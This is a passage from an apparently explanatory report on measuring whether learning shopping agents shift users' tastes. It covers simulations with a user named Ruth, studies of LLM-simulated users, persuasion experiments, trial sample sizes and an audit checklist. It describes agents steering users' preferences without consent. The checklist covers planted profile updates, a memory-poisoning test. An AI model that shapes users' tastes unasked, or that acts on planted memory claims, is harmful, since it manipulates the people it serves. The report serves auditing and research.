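3. With a learning agent, the software buys whichever brand leads its record and adds each purchase to that record, so it buys A every week.

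The table shows her average chance of choosing brand A when alone, over many repetitions with k = 0.05.

| Week | No agent | Frozen profile | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 12 | 60% | 65% | 78% |
| 26 | 60% | 67% | 89% |

After half a year, using an agent with a slightly wrong profile has moved Ruth's taste by 7 points, and the agent's learning has moved it by another 22. A tester who left out the run with the frozen profile would attribute all 29 points to learning. The tester also needs the run with no agent to see that even a fixed profile can change a person's taste.

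The tester can measure delay in the same test by adding scripted events to all three runs, such as a doctor's advice to cut down on caffeine. The agent must never see p, or it could aim for that value. A run with k = 0 is a useful check, because any influence measured in it must come from a fault in the test.

The result depends heavily on k. At k = 0.01, the learning agent moves Ruth by 9 points in half a year instead of 29, and nobody knows the right value for coffee, let alone for news. Real users may also respond in ways this rule leaves out. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) mentions gradual shifts in preference, trying alternatives after a bad result and abandoning a service, and leaves open how to represent them. Such a simulation can show that one agent design shifts users' preferences more than another across a range of assumptions, but it can't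 predict how far a real person will move.

### How far to trust simulated users

A tester could replace the formula with a language model that plays Ruth and decides when to change its mind. Language models are poor at this, although the approach looks more realistic. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The models played the original poster and were given 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't.

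The models misjudged 41 to 46 percent of the replies, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were between 0.079 and 0.178. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was far too easy to persuade, while GLM-4.7 was too hard to persuade. Choosing a model to play the user therefore sets k to an unknown value.

The models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more open to replies that brought in new material. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals, so a simulation could miss an agent that steers its user this way. Agreement between several simulators does not show that they respond as people would, because Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

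Simulated users are also too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Short messages made up 29 percent of what people sent and 1 percent of what GPT-4o sent, while polite messages made up 15 percent and 49 percent. People also complained when the agent made mistakes, while simulators tended to politely try something else. A test that relies on simulated users to object to a bad purchase would make an agent's corrections look more dependable than they are.

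The simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18 percent of the scale, so a simulated user's approval of a change in its own preferences would be weak evidence. An attempt to fix this with better instructions lowered one simulator's overall score for resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of simulator affects results for some groups more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulators were worst at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

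These studies tested short conversations, and simulators could do better or worse over simulated months. For now, it makes sense to use simulators to screen many agent designs cheaply and discard those that steer users under most assumptions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

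### What experiments with people have measured

Experiments show that AI systems can shift people's choices and opinions within a single session. This can happen without any attempt at persuasion. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, for example, people accepted more faulty plans after answering questions about their preferences.

People don't always notice what changed their minds. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined how people and an AI changed each other's opinions over several turns of conversation. Among participants who ended up changing their view, logical arguments led to a shift 50 percent of the time, but people rated only 34 percent of those messages as persuasive. Messages that encouraged them to consider real organisations or sources led to a shift 83 percent of the time. These figures exclude participants who kept their view, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive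 the AI was in general. But they suggest that asking Ruth whether her agent has influenced her would miss some of the influence.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a way to protect people from AI persuasion. Before meeting a persuasive AI in one of three scenarios, including hotel recommendations, some participants did an exercise in which they played a language model going through training. The exercise reduced the odds that the AI would persuade them by 42 percent (odds ratio 0.58). If the AI would otherwise have persuaded half the participants, it would persuade about 37 percent of them after the exercise. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

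In the hotel scenario, participants who had done the exercise also found the AI more truthful and socially responsible. People can therefore trust a system more even as it influences their choices less, which is another reason to measure trust and influence separately.

None of these experiments involved an agent that learns about one person for months. Small pushes could add up over that time, or people could get used to them and stop responding.

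### A trial with real people

A trial could randomly assign people to the same three groups as the simulation. One group does its own shopping, one has an agent with a frozen profile, and one has an agent that learns. Participants with agents shouldn't know which version they have. All participants need to know that the agent might change their tastes, and the trial should stick to harmless products such as coffee.

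The group without an agent is essential because preferences change anyway. For HorizonBench, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of these experiences, between two and five of the ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise, and most participants were young adults who worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, a company that simply compared its users' preferences in January and April would find many changes that its agent hadn't caused.

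To measure preferences away from the agent, the researchers would have participants choose products every few weeks on a plain test page that the researchers run, with no agent, no advertising and the items in random order. Participants would receive one of the products they chose, so they have a reason to choose carefully. The researchers should hold the sessions at the same time of day for everyone, because hunger affects what people want.

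The test itself can also change preferences. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference at first. The wording and order of questions matter too. Every group should therefore take the same tests equally often, and some people in each group should take only the final test, to show whether the earlier tests made a difference.

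At the end of the study, everyone shops without an agent for, say, four weeks and then takes the test again. If the groups no longer differ, the agent had only a temporary effect. If people from the learning group still choose brand A more often, the effect has continued after they stopped using the agent.

Researchers should ask participants at the start which changes in their preferences they would welcome. At the end, they should show participants how their choices have moved and ask whether they approve. Asking only at the end is not enough, because someone who has come to love brand A will probably approve of having done so. A change that a person wanted beforehand and still approves of afterwards, such as eating more vegetables, is a success. If the person approves of a change only afterwards, it counts as influence without prior consent, and researchers should report it separately.

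### How many people the trial needs

Suppose half the people with a frozen profile choose brand A on the final test, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in the learning group. For the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

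With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,600 people.

| Difference from 50% | People per group |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 10 points | about 380 |
| 20 points | about 90 |

Three groups would then need about 4,800 people in total, which means recruiting 6,000 if a fifth of them drop out. Comparing every pair of groups takes three tests, which makes a false positive more likely. Using a stricter significance threshold to correct for this raises the number needed from about 1,600 to about 2,100 per group.

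The researchers need fewer people if each person makes more choices. If everyone makes 20 test choices, and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, they need about a third as many people, or 520 per group. The reduction is limited because 20 choices by one person provide less information than one choice each by 20 people.

A trial that finds no difference between groups may not rule one out. With 1,600 people per group making one choice each, a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. For an agent with a hundred million users, that could mean several million people with a changed preference, so the company should publish the range and not just report that it found no significant effect.

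### Testing with one user

Ruth can't recruit 4,800 people, but she could test her own agent by turning its learning off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing those weeks with the rest. This works well for effects that stop when learning stops, such as needless questions or wrong items in the basket.

Comparing weeks with learning to weeks without it understates lasting influence, because the influence carries over into the weeks without learning. Suppose the agent learns in ten of twenty weeks, chosen at random. Each week of learning moves Ruth's taste towards brand A by 2 points, and nothing moves it back. By the end, her taste has shifted by 20 points. But the weeks without learning show almost as much of the shift, because they come after weeks with it. On average, her taste for brand A would be only 1 point higher in weeks with learning than in weeks without it, and she might conclude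 that the agent had hardly affected her.

A user who switches her agent's learning on and off could compare how much her taste changes within each week, which would be 2 points with learning and none without. This works only if the agent influences her immediately, and a habit may take a month to form. She could also ignore the first few weeks after each switch, so that the effect of the previous setting has time to fade. If that effect halves every week, leaving out three weeks removes seven eighths of it, but no gap is long enough if the effect is permanent.

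A single user also makes too few choices to reveal small effects. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 choices with learning and 1,600 without, which would take more than 60 years at one coffee purchase a week. One user can therefore detect large, reversible effects, but only the developer, with many users, can measure small or lasting ones.

### An audit checklist for a deployed agent

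An auditor can check one agent for all five problems if its developer keeps the right records. "Stop learning" means that the agent keeps working from the profile the user last approved, without updating it. The limits in the last column are suggestions that no study has tested, and the developer should set its own limits before seeing any results.

| Problem | What to log | What to compare | What should stop learning |
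|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | When the user reports or confirms a change, and the first action that follows it | Days between the two, for each kind of preference | The user corrects the same outdated note three times |
| False updates | Every profile edit, with the old text, the source and the reason | A sample of edits against the user's own account | The user rejects more than one edit in ten |
| Planted updates | Where each claim came from and whose preference it describes | Harmless test claims on the auditor's own pages against what enters the profile | A test claim affects a purchase or a message |
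| Scope errors | Which notes the agent used in each task | Each note's scope against the task | The agent takes an irreversible action because of a note that didn't apply |
| Influence | Every offer, including ignored ones, and who made each choice | Choices made without the agent, by users with learning and users with a frozen profile | The gap passes the limit, and users had not asked for the change |

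The auditor also needs to rerun the tests whenever the developer changes the underlying model, because models differ widely in how they act on their notes, as Liang and colleagues found in their experiment on permissions.

An agent that is slow to follow its user needs a different repair from one that steers them. If the problem is delay, the software should suspend only the outdated note and ask the user about it, because freezing the whole profile would make the delay worse. If the problem is a planted or false note, the developer can restore an earlier version of the profile and check what else came from the same source.

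Restoring the profile doesn't reverse a change in the user's own taste. If the trial shows that the agent moved people towards brand A, the developer should tell Ruth, show her how her choices have shifted and let her decide whether to keep the habit. The agent should start learning again only after she has read and approved the profile, and it should begin by letting her choose the coffee herself.
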